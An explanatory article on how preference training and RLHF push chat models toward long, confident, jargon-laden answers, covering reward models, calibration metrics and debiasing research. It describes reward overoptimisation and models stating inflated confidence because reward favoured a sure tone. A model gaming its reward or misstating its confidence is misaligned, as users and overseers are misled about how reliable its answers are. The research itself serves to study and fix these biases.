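# Why Chat-Tuned Language Models Become Overconfident and Verbose

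## How a text predictor is trained into a chat assistant

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models and share a recognisable style. Their answers are long and sound confident, change little when users repeat a question, and often end with an offer of further help. The models start by learning from internet text, most of which does not read like this. The style appears in later stages of training, when developers turn a general text predictor into an assistant that answers people.

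### From web text to dialogue

Training starts with prediction. Developers take an enormous body of text, cut it into tokens (words or fragments of words), and adjust the network until it gives a high probability to each token in view of the tokens before it. The product of this stage is a base model. The probability that it assigns to a whole answer y after a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of the single tokens:

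p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|x, y₁) · … · p(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's distribution, appends it, and repeats.

A base model contains a great deal of information, but it continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, named George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a law on internet gambling, plant breeders' rights and a note about the calendar for 2009. All of this is plausible as web text. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, replied with two sentences that named Bush and gave the dates of his two terms. Post-training is the whole process that turns a base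 model into a chat model.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect example dialogues, each with a request and a good reply, and continue the same next-token training on this much smaller dataset. Special markers separate the user's words from the assistant's, so the model learns where a reply begins and ends. Training counts only prediction errors in the reply, because the model doesn't need to get better at writing the user's half. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model whose recipe others copied, used about 10,000 such examples by Lambert's account. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them generated by other language models.

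After supervised fine-tuning, the model answers questions. But this training only raises the probability, token by token, of the one reply the dataset contains for each prompt. The data contain nothing about whether another reply would have been better or much worse.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

In preference training, a rater compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The rater may be a person or, in most of the popular open datasets today, another language model. The resulting record contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the reason for the choice. A rater who picked one answer because the other contained an error leaves the same record as a rater who picked it because it read more smoothly, and raters do tend to prefer certain styles.

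They also disagree with each other. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the disagreement between raters at 37% in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. A sensible model of such choices has to deal in probabilities, and nearly everyone uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

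P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores predict an even split. If A's score is higher by 1, the prediction is that raters will prefer A 73% of the time. This rises to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3.

The scores come from a reward model. Developers usually take the fine-tuned language model, attach a small layer that outputs a single number, and train it on the preference pairs with the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the model's score for an answer. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower, so the pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order change its parameters most.

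Only differences between scores for answers to the same prompt are meaningful. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 4 for an answer about tax and a score of 2 for an answer about cooking therefore do not show that the tax answer is better. Within one prompt, though, the reward model can rank any number of answers that no rater has seen, which makes the next stage affordable.

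### Reinforcement learning against the score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chat model writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the chat model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become likelier. The literature calls the model under training the policy, π. It also keeps a frozen copy from before this stage, the reference policy π_ref. Training looks for the policy that maximises

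E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference, and β sets its strength. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the policy often writes things that the reference would almost never write.

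This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in full. The idea is short enough to give here. Flip the sign of the objective and divide by β, and it becomes the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β, which training should make as small as possible. That expression is the logarithm of π divided by π_ref · exp(r/β). Divide the latter by its sum over all possible answers, Z(x), and it becomes a proper probability distribution, so the whole average turns into a KL divergence between the policy and this new distribution, minus a term that does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore

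π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for an answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. A small β makes that growth steep. Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to two answers whose scores differ by 1, which means raters prefer the better one 73% of the time. At β = 1, the optimal policy also produces the better answer 73% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds in favor of the better answer are e^10, or about 22,000 to 1. Slocum and colleagues report that practitioners typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.01, the odds are 22,000 to 1 even when the scores differ by only 0.1 and raters prefer the better answer just 52.5% of the time.

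The formula describes the result of perfect training, which real runs only approach. The value of β also means little on its own, since multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing β by that number, as Lamparth and colleagues note. A β of 0.05 with one reward model can therefore be a looser constraint than a β of 0.02 with another.

### DPO and RLVR

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, aims for the same optimum without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x). Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so it is infeasible to compute, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two scores. This leaves a loss that developers can apply directly to preference pairs: −log σ(β · log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)]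 − β · log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]). The policy itself now serves as the reward model. DPO takes little compute and is stable, but Lambert describes one oddity. Because the loss depends only on the margin between the two answers, the probabilities of both can fall during training as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability must then go to text that appears in neither answer.

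Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check of whether the answer is correct. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A program extracts the final number from the model's answer and returns a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 if it is not. For code, the check runs a set of tests. The check doesn't depend on how the answer reads, which removes one way for style to increase the reward. But a check this simple gives a reward of 0 to both a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance. Many developers drop the KL penalty in this stage because a correctness check is harder to exploit than a learned score. RLVR produced the "reasoning" models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, that write out long working before they answer.

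Most current assistants have been through several of these stages. Tülu 3 was trained with supervised fine-tuning, then on about a million preference pairs, then with RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1 alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and finished on a mixture of verifiable rewards and preference reward models. By 2026 Xiaomi, Nvidia and others were training separate specialist models and then distilling them into one. The companies behind the most widely used assistants do not publish full recipes, so outsiders can rarely tell which stage produced a given habit. Much of the firmer evidence therefore comes from open models, where researchers can compare one checkpoint with the next.

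### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

A reward model is a proxy for the judgement of raters, who themselves stand in for the people who will use the product, and it is trained on a limited number of comparisons. Reinforcement learning pushes the language model hard towards whatever answers score well, including answers that the reward model overrates. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

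The historical source for the size of the effect is Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human raters and called its scores "gold". It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. On those labels they trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a chat model against the proxies while they kept track of the gold score. The proxy score went on climbing. The gold score rose at first, flattened and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed the curve

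R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants that they fitted to the data. (They write them α and β; this β has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) Bigger proxies and more comparisons made the decline milder. The KL penalty, rather surprisingly, did not improve the bargain: at any given distance from the starting model the gold score was the same with or without it, so the penalty worked much like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may be sensitive to their training settings.

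Overoptimization also occurs in DPO, although DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO-type methods well when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, link how far a developer can safely push optimization to the amount of preference data. They repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best attainable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their theory implies that the KL budget, the distance a policy can usefully move from its reference, should grow with the logarithm itself, so doubling it would require roughly squaring the number of comparisons.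 They selected and reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy, so the rule still needs to be tested under ordinary reinforcement learning.

Lambert's examples of over-optimisation include verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. Strictly, the term applies only when the reward model scores an answer higher than raters would. If raters prefer a longer answer, a reward model that scores it higher is accurate, and any fault lies in the raters' choice. Experiments with a gold model can detect only inflated scores, not flaws in the raters' choices, because they define the gold score as correct.

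### What "confidence" can mean

Researchers in this literature use "confidence" to mean three different things, and an assistant can be high on one and low on another. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) separate them roughly as follows.

Token probabilities are the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens of its answer. Every answer has them, but users of chat products normally don't see them. They measure how likely the wording is, which is not quite the same as how likely the answer is to be right. For example, when asked for Australia's capital, a model might put 50% on "Canberra" and 40% on "The" as the first word, because the reply could start either way. For longer answers, researchers therefore often sample several replies, group those with the same meaning, and measure how the probability is spread over the groups.

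Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "90%" or "fairly certain". Tone is the wording that signals certainty or doubt without anyone asking, and it is the only signal most users get. It includes hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", refusals to answer, and flat statements with no hedge.

Any of the three can be compared with the facts. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, use the word only for comparisons with correctness, a usage worth keeping. If a model writes "90%" while its token probability is 60%, the two signals disagree, but that doesn't show which is miscalibrated,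 because token probabilities can be wrong too.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps with weights for the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m. Suppose a model gives ten answers at a stated confidence of 90% and six are right. The gap is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30, and with no other answers that is the ECE. Add ten more answers at 60%, of which six are right, and the second bin has no gap, so the ECE drops to 0.15.

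ECE has known defects. Its value depends on the choice of bins, and because it uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. It can also be zero when the stated confidence doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the extreme case of a model that attaches its overall accuracy to every answer. If the model is right 60% of the time and always writes "60%", its ECE is zero. Many studies therefore also measure ranking with AUROC, the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. The model that always writes "60%" has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

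### Two explanations for the sure tone

In the earlier example, the model gave ten answers with 90% confidence, and six were right. This 30-point gap between confidence and accuracy has two possible explanations, which would require different fixes.

The misjudgement explanation is that the model's own estimate of its accuracy is wrong. This estimate has to be something researchers can measure without relying on what the model says about itself, which could be the token probability of the answer, the share of repeated samples that agree with it, or the output of a small classifier applied to the network's internal activations. If those quantities are also near 90%, the text accurately reports a bad estimate, and changing only the wording would not address the cause.

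The reward explanation holds that the model's internal estimate is sound and that reward shapes what the model writes. If so, the internal quantities would sit near 60%, or at least be higher for the six right answers than for the four wrong ones, while the model writes "90%" throughout because confident-sounding answers received more reward in training. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) calls it a "readout failure" when an internal signal exists but does not reach the text. To support the reward explanation, someone has to show both that a readout failure exists and that reward caused it, for instance by changing the reward and seeing the stated confidence change.

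Both explanations can hold at once. If a model is right 60% of the time, its internal estimate is 75% and it states 90%, then the inflated estimate and the overstatement each account for half of the gap. They can also share a cause. Reinforcement learning with a small β raises the probabilities of favoured answers, and researchers use those probabilities, among other quantities, to measure the internal estimate.

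## What raters choose and what reward models learn from them

A confident tone can raise an answer's reward in two ways. Raters may pick the more confident-sounding of two answers when they cannot tell which is right, and a reward model trained on their choices may give tone more weight than the raters did. Researchers have tested people and reward models separately, usually by changing an answer's style while trying to keep its content the same.

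### How wording changes human judgement

In an early experiment, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under instructions that the raters never saw. One instruction asked for an authoritative, persuasive answer, and another for a cautious one, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Separate groups of crowdworkers then rated each answer's quality from 1 to 5, marked its errors and judged how assertive it sounded. Because an instruction about tone can also change how many mistakes a model makes, the researchers checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error and used their labels as an estimate of the truth.

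The crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and they missed more in assertive answers than in cautious ones. The most telling evidence is that they marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction about tone, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Quality ratings also correlated with assertiveness (0.68), but this is weaker evidence because good answers may simply sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their own labels are not strictly unbiased.

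In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined RLHF datasets and found that human raters are biased against uncertain language. They blame this bias for the reluctance of preference-trained models to express doubt. They suggest that developers could swap the labels on some of the affected pairs, but this might introduce new, unknown biases.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured whether people act on an answer, not just whether they choose it. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese, and gave them hard geography questions, half of them in English. For each question, participants saw only the opening words of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They never saw the answer itself, so they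 had to decide from the wording alone.

Participants relied on strongly worded openings about 65% of the time on average (55% in French, 62% in German, 66% in English and 79% in Japanese). People tend to rely even more on plain openings such as "The answer is...", which have no marker of certainty. A model can therefore gain trust just by leaving out the hedge, without adding a word like "definitely".

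The Japanese results also show that more hedging does not always make readers more cautious. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, hedged far more in Japanese than in English, in line with how people use the two languages. But the same bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues multiplied the rate of reliance on strong wording by the share of GPT-4o's strongly worded exam answers that were wrong. The product, a rough probability that a strongly worded answer is wrong and a reader relies on it, was 7% for English and 12% for Japanese. The model's error rates are now dated, but the reliance rates probably hold up better.

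### What raters do when they cannot check

A refusal is easy to see, but to find a factual error, a rater has to know the subject or look it up, often for a small fixed payment. In the 2023 experiment, agreement between crowdworkers was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement. Hosking and colleagues also found that refusals lowered the overall quality rating the most, and that factual errors lowered it much less.

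Raters also let their general impression of an answer influence specific judgements. To check their attention, the study sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different request. They rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factually accurate, even though they had instructions to judge the facts regardless of the request.

If confident speakers are right more often than hesitant ones, a rater with no better information does well to choose the confident answer. But confident wording is a much weaker sign of accuracy in a language model. In the tests by Rathi and colleagues, GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, and two Llama models from Meta were no more accurate.

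Suppose a rater checks the facts in half of all pairs and picks the correct answer whenever the check separates the two. In every other case, the rater picks the surer answer 70% of the time. A wrong but assertive answer then beats a correct but hedged one in 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of comparisons. If both answers are correct, or both are wrong, checking cannot decide between them, and the surer one wins 70% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, that win rate corresponds to a score gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The rater never decided to reward tone, but a reward model that fits these choices well will score the surer of two equally accurate answers about 0.85 points higher.

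Length can serve as the same kind of cue, because a long answer looks thorough. In a 2023 study of programming questions by Kabir and colleagues, cited by Hosking and colleagues, people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attribute the preference for ChatGPT's answers to their verbose, chatty style.

### Reward models and stated confidence

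*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared chat models that had only supervised fine-tuning with versions that also had preference training. Each model answered a multiple-choice question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The models with only supervised fine-tuning used a wide range of scores, while the preference-trained ones gave mostly high scores.

To test whether reward models could be responsible, they took about 3,000 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test that pairs a better answer with a worse one. They added an instruction to state confidence on the same scale and attached a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the answers. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were from 0 to 3. Because the scores were unrelated to the quality of the answers, an unbiased reward model should not reward a bad answer for having a high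 one.

The table gives results for two reward models, ArmoRM and one built on Llama 3, and for Tulu 2 DPO. Tulu 2 DPO is a chat model, but it can serve as a reward model because DPO gives every policy an implicit way to score responses. The last column gives results for the Llama 3 reward model after a repair described below.

| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO | Llama 3 reward model | Llama 3 after repair |
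|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence attached: better answer wins | 92% | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| Better answer twice: high confidence wins | 97% | 60% | 97% | 64% |
| Worse answer twice: high confidence wins | 87% | 59% | 94% | 38% |
| Worse answer with high confidence beats better answer with low | 59% | 36% | 52% | 31% |

ArmoRM ranked the original pairs correctly 92% of the time. When the worse answer had a high confidence score and the better one had a low score, it ranked the worse answer first in most cases. The DPO model showed a much weaker form of the same bias. The worse answers in RewardBench are not all factually wrong, so the test shows a preference for high confidence regardless of quality in general, rather than truth specifically.

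Leng and colleagues tried two repairs, both for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. One repair retrains the reward model. Each answer appears with a high and a low confidence score, and the loss is

−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

This pushes the reward model to score the answer raters chose higher when it is given with high confidence, and the answer they rejected higher when it is given with low confidence. It needs no list of correct answers because it treats the raters' choice as correct. Any mistakes the raters made therefore carry over.

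The other repair leaves the reward model alone and changes how PPO uses its score. A program strips the confidence statement from the answer, obtains the score r₀ for what remains, and compares it with r̄, a running average of recent scores. If the model stated confidence s, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the final reward is

r = r₀ + 2 · (r₀ − r̄) · (s − 0.5)

An answer that scores 1 point above the average gains 0.8 points if the model stated 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it stated 10%. The signs reverse for an answer 1 point below the average, so high confidence now raises the reward only when the answer is better than average.

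They tested both repairs on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with six datasets and two ways of prompting, for 24 settings in all. Compared with plain PPO, retraining the reward model lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in 23 settings, and adjusting the reward lowered it in all 24. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, stayed about the same. Llama 3 scored 8.00 after plain PPO, and 8.05 and 7.87 with the two repairs. The repairs mostly lowered the confidence the models stated, and did less to make that confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, which measures this separation, improved in only 13 settings with the retrained reward model and 16 with the adjusted reward.

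Llama 3's results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, show that ECE can fall because a model gets more answers right, even if it stays just as confident. With step-by-step working, plain PPO raised accuracy from 55% to 74% and lowered ECE from 0.44 to 0.26. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which comes to about 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after. The same sum is 96% with the retrained reward model and 92% with the adjusted reward, at an accuracy of 76 to 77%. Leng and colleagues write that plain PPO harms calibration, yet Llama 3's ECE fell in 9 of its 12 settings.

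The cleanest evidence on cause comes from a control run in which the model was asked for confidence statements during PPO but the original, biased reward model was kept. For short answers from Llama 3, AUROC dropped to between 0.50 and 0.52, so stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Replacing only the reward model with the retrained one lowered ECE in all 24 settings. The reward can therefore change the confidence a model states. The experiment did not test whether the model had a sound internal estimate of its accuracy.

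### Why a hedge costs points even on a wrong answer

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested how five reward models score hedges rather than confidence numbers. Three were from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the model then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and one was from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth was an older model from 2023 built on DeBERTa, a smaller type of network.

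They began by stating how a good scorer should behave on questions it is able to judge:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

A correct answer should always score higher than a wrong one. Among correct answers, the direct version should score at least as high as the hedged one, and among wrong answers, the hedged version should score at least as high as the direct one. A scorer cannot meet this standard by deducting a fixed number of points, h, for every hedge unless h = 0, because the correct answers require h ≥ 0 and the wrong answers require h ≤ 0. To reward directness in correct answers and caution in wrong ones, the scorer has to tell which answers are correct.

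The order also determines when a chat model gains by hedging. Let a be the points that a hedge costs on a correct answer, and b the points that it earns on a wrong one. If the chat model is right with probability p, adding a hedge changes its expected reward by

−p · a + (1 − p) · b

If both a and b are positive, hedging raises the expected score whenever p is below b/(a + b). When a = b, the model should hedge if it is more likely wrong than right. If b is negative, hedging loses points on wrong answers as well as right ones, so it lowers the expected score for every p. Even a chat model with a perfect estimate of its own accuracy would then score higher on average by not hedging.

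Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..." on questions from four datasets covering maths, reasoning and general knowledge. When the answer was wrong, all five reward models scored the direct version higher overall. The leaderboard's top model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher less than 1% of the time on maths questions and at most 10% of the time on the other datasets. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and dataset was the Allen Institute's model on PlausibleQA, a general-knowledge set, where the hedged wrong answer scored higher 63% of the time.

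The reward models' accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not. On maths questions, the top model scored the hedged correct answer above the direct wrong one in only 26.5% of cases.

The top reward model penalised hedges almost equally whether or not it could identify the correct answer. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, it scored a direct correct answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the correct answer first, and 98.6% of the time when it had not. This mostly rules out the defence that it penalises hedges only when it can identify the answer and a hedge would add nothing. However, the tests used a single stock phrase in very short answers, and a specific statement of doubt in a longer reply might score better.

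### A length bias that has partly reversed

Older reward models are known to favour long answers. Fein and colleagues tested this with GSM8K, where a solution can be lengthened without changing the answer. For each problem, they had a correct solution of about 171 words, a wrong solution of about 184 words, and a longer version of the correct solution of about 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should rank the correct solution above the wrong one equally often whether the correct solution is short or long. The table shows these results alongside the average accuracy each model lost across all four datasets when the correct answer was hedged.

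| Reward model | Short correct solution beats wrong one | Long correct solution beats wrong one | Accuracy lost to a hedge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 |

The DeBERTa model could not tell correct solutions from wrong ones at similar lengths, and its 84% success with long correct solutions comes from the length alone. All four newer models have the opposite bias and more often rank a short wrong solution above a long correct one. This bias lowered the accuracy of the Allen Institute's model by 25 points. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers curated to remove the old preference for length. Developers do not seem to have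 made a similar correction for hedges, which the four newer models penalise two to three times as heavily as the DeBERTa model does.

The common account, that reward models score long and confident answers higher, is therefore partly out of date on length. Maths solutions are an unusual case, because the extra 300 words were padding around a fixed answer. On the more varied answers in RewardBench 2, scores still rose with length for all five models, with rank correlations of 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the others. Some of this increase may be deserved, since longer answers to open questions can contain more useful information.

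### Lists, jargon and vague claims

People choose longer and more heavily formatted answers on average. In about 50,000 human votes from a public arena, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160, and lists appeared in 39% of winners and 32% of losers (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025, *From Lists to Emojis*). These figures do not show that people like length or lists for their own sake, because better answers may also be longer and more structured.

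*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by rewriting answers. For each question, a language model produced two versions that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, technical jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness. Both versions were rewrites, so that traces of rewriting would not distinguish them. Three people then judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

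Averaged over the five features, the correlation between a feature and the human choice was −0.12, a mild dislike. The correlation with the reward models' choice was +0.36. On vagueness and jargon, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. Their choices were closest to people's on lists, which both groups favored.

Lists and jargon therefore need different explanations. A reward model that scores lists highly matches its raters' preferences, but one that scores jargon highly favours it much more than its raters do. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time, close to an even split. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. Jargon may accompany real expertise in ordinary data, and a reward model can learn to reward the jargon instead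 of the expertise. The reward models still favoured jargon after the rewriting separated it from expertise, though people no longer did.

How little it takes to create such a bias became clear when Zhang and colleagues planted one on purpose. They removed every pair that contained a list from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It scored an answer with a list above the same answer without one 51% of the time, which is practically neutral. Then they added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the other did not:

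| Share of added pairs | List version wins |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

With lists, one added pair in about 700 was enough to produce most of the effect. With bold text, the effect grew more slowly at first but went further, from 57.5% without added pairs to 88% when they made up 0.7% of the data. The loss function helps explain this. The two answers in an added pair differ only in the list, so the reward model can reduce its loss on that pair only by rewarding the list. The remaining data contain no lists, so no other pair counteracts this. Real datasets do include counterexamples, which makes this close to a worst case. Still, a cue can acquire a large weight from a small number of consistent examples if nothing else in the data contradicts them.

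The way raters judge answers can limit the problem at its source. In UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4, preferred and rejected answers differed less in format than in other data GPT-4 had judged. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-4 had to score helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately before the scores were averaged. Scoring truthfulness separately leaves a rater less room to rely on a general impression.

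### Removing a cue from the score

Zhang and colleagues tried deleting every pair that contained bold text or lists, but this removed 57% of their data and left the reward model worse at ranking answers. They did better with a reward model that has two outputs, one for quality and one for format. Training pushes the correlation between the quality output and the number of list items towards zero, while the format output captures the part of the preference that lists explain. The preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 54%, with no loss on RewardBench.

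Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and kept the other answer as the preferred one. Retraining on these pairs reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8% and 17.1%. For length, it fell by only 3.4%. For lists, where the reward models had already matched human preferences, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the new examples trained the models to penalize lists, which people like.

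Neither method is much use to someone who has only a finished reward model. For that case, Fein and colleagues intervene inside the network. Just before it produces a score, a reward model represents the answer as a long list of numbers, the vector h. They average this vector over many hedged answers and over the same answers without the hedge, and take the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction p that stands for hedging. They then subtract the part of h that lies along it:

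h′ = h − α(p · h)p

With α = 1, the component along p disappears completely, and the reward model scores what is left.

After this step, no model lost as much as 2 points of average accuracy to a hedge, and two gained slightly from one. The scores also moved closer to the order a good scorer would give. On MMLU, the top model now put the direct version of a correct answer first 65% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, and 34% when it had not. Removing a direction for length also narrowed the gap between short and long maths solutions, from 25 points to 6 for the Allen Institute's model. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed within a percentage point of its original 70.1%.

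The strength α must be chosen carefully, because a direction can contain useful information as well as the bias. In a related test, Fein and colleagues used answers that ended with a statement of low, medium or high confidence, and measured how well the level each reward model favoured correlated with correctness. For the Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1, but at α = 1.5 it fell to 0.01. The top model's correlation was highest at α = 0.5 and fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at α = 1. The method also failed on flattery in the form of agreement with the user. Removing that direction made the reward models give less credit for agreeing with users, whether the users were right or wrong.

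*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the last layer of the reward model instead. When the score is a weighted sum w · h, this is the same kind of operation as editing h, since w · (h − α(p · h)p) equals (w − α(w · p)p) · h. Its contribution is to choose the direction and strength separately for each cue and to decide which cues to correct for each new dataset. The cues that mattered most differed between reward models and between datasets, which suggests that no single fixed correction would suit them all.

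Liu and colleagues built a test from human arena votes in which style conflicts with the human choice. Five unedited reward models agreed with the voters only 33% of the time on average, well below the 50% expected by chance. One of them, from the same Skywork-Reward-V2 family that penalised padded maths solutions, agreed 23% of the time, so curated training data had not removed its style bias in open conversation. The edits raised the average to 51%. Liu and colleagues also used one of the reward models to train a small chat model. Its answers grew from 274 words to 331 with the original scores, but only to 285 with the edited ones, and an independent judge model rated the shorter answers slightly higher.

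## How a small preference for length becomes long answers

The formula for the optimal policy, π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β), also shows how much training changes any measurable feature of a chat model's answers. Length is the easiest feature to track because researchers have measured it at every step from the preference data to the finished model.

### How fast a feature grows

Write t for 1/β, so that t = 0 gives the reference model and a larger t means stronger optimisation. Let g(y) be some feature of an answer y, such as its number of tokens. For a given prompt x, the average of that feature under the optimal policy is

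m(t) = Σ g(y) · π_ref(y|x) · e^(t·r(x, y)) / Σ π_ref(y|x) · e^(t·r(x, y))

where both sums run over all possible answers. Differentiating either sum with respect to t multiplies each of its terms by r(x, y), and the quotient rule then gives

m′(t) = E_t[g · r] − E_t[g] · E_t[r] = Cov_t(g, r)

Here E_t is the average over answers the policy writes at strength t. A feature's average therefore changes with 1/β at a rate equal to the feature's covariance with the reward.

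Suppose the reference model's answers to a prompt vary in length with a standard deviation of 100 tokens, their rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between length and reward is 0.3. The covariance is 0.3 × 100 × 1 = 30, so when 1/β is near zero, the average answer grows by about 30 tokens per unit of 1/β. This correlation is modest, since length accounts for 9% of the variance in rewards.

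The same rule applies to the average reward, which rises at a rate equal to the reward's variance, here 1 point per unit of 1/β. Near the start, each point of reward the policy gains therefore comes with about 30 extra tokens, whatever the value of β.

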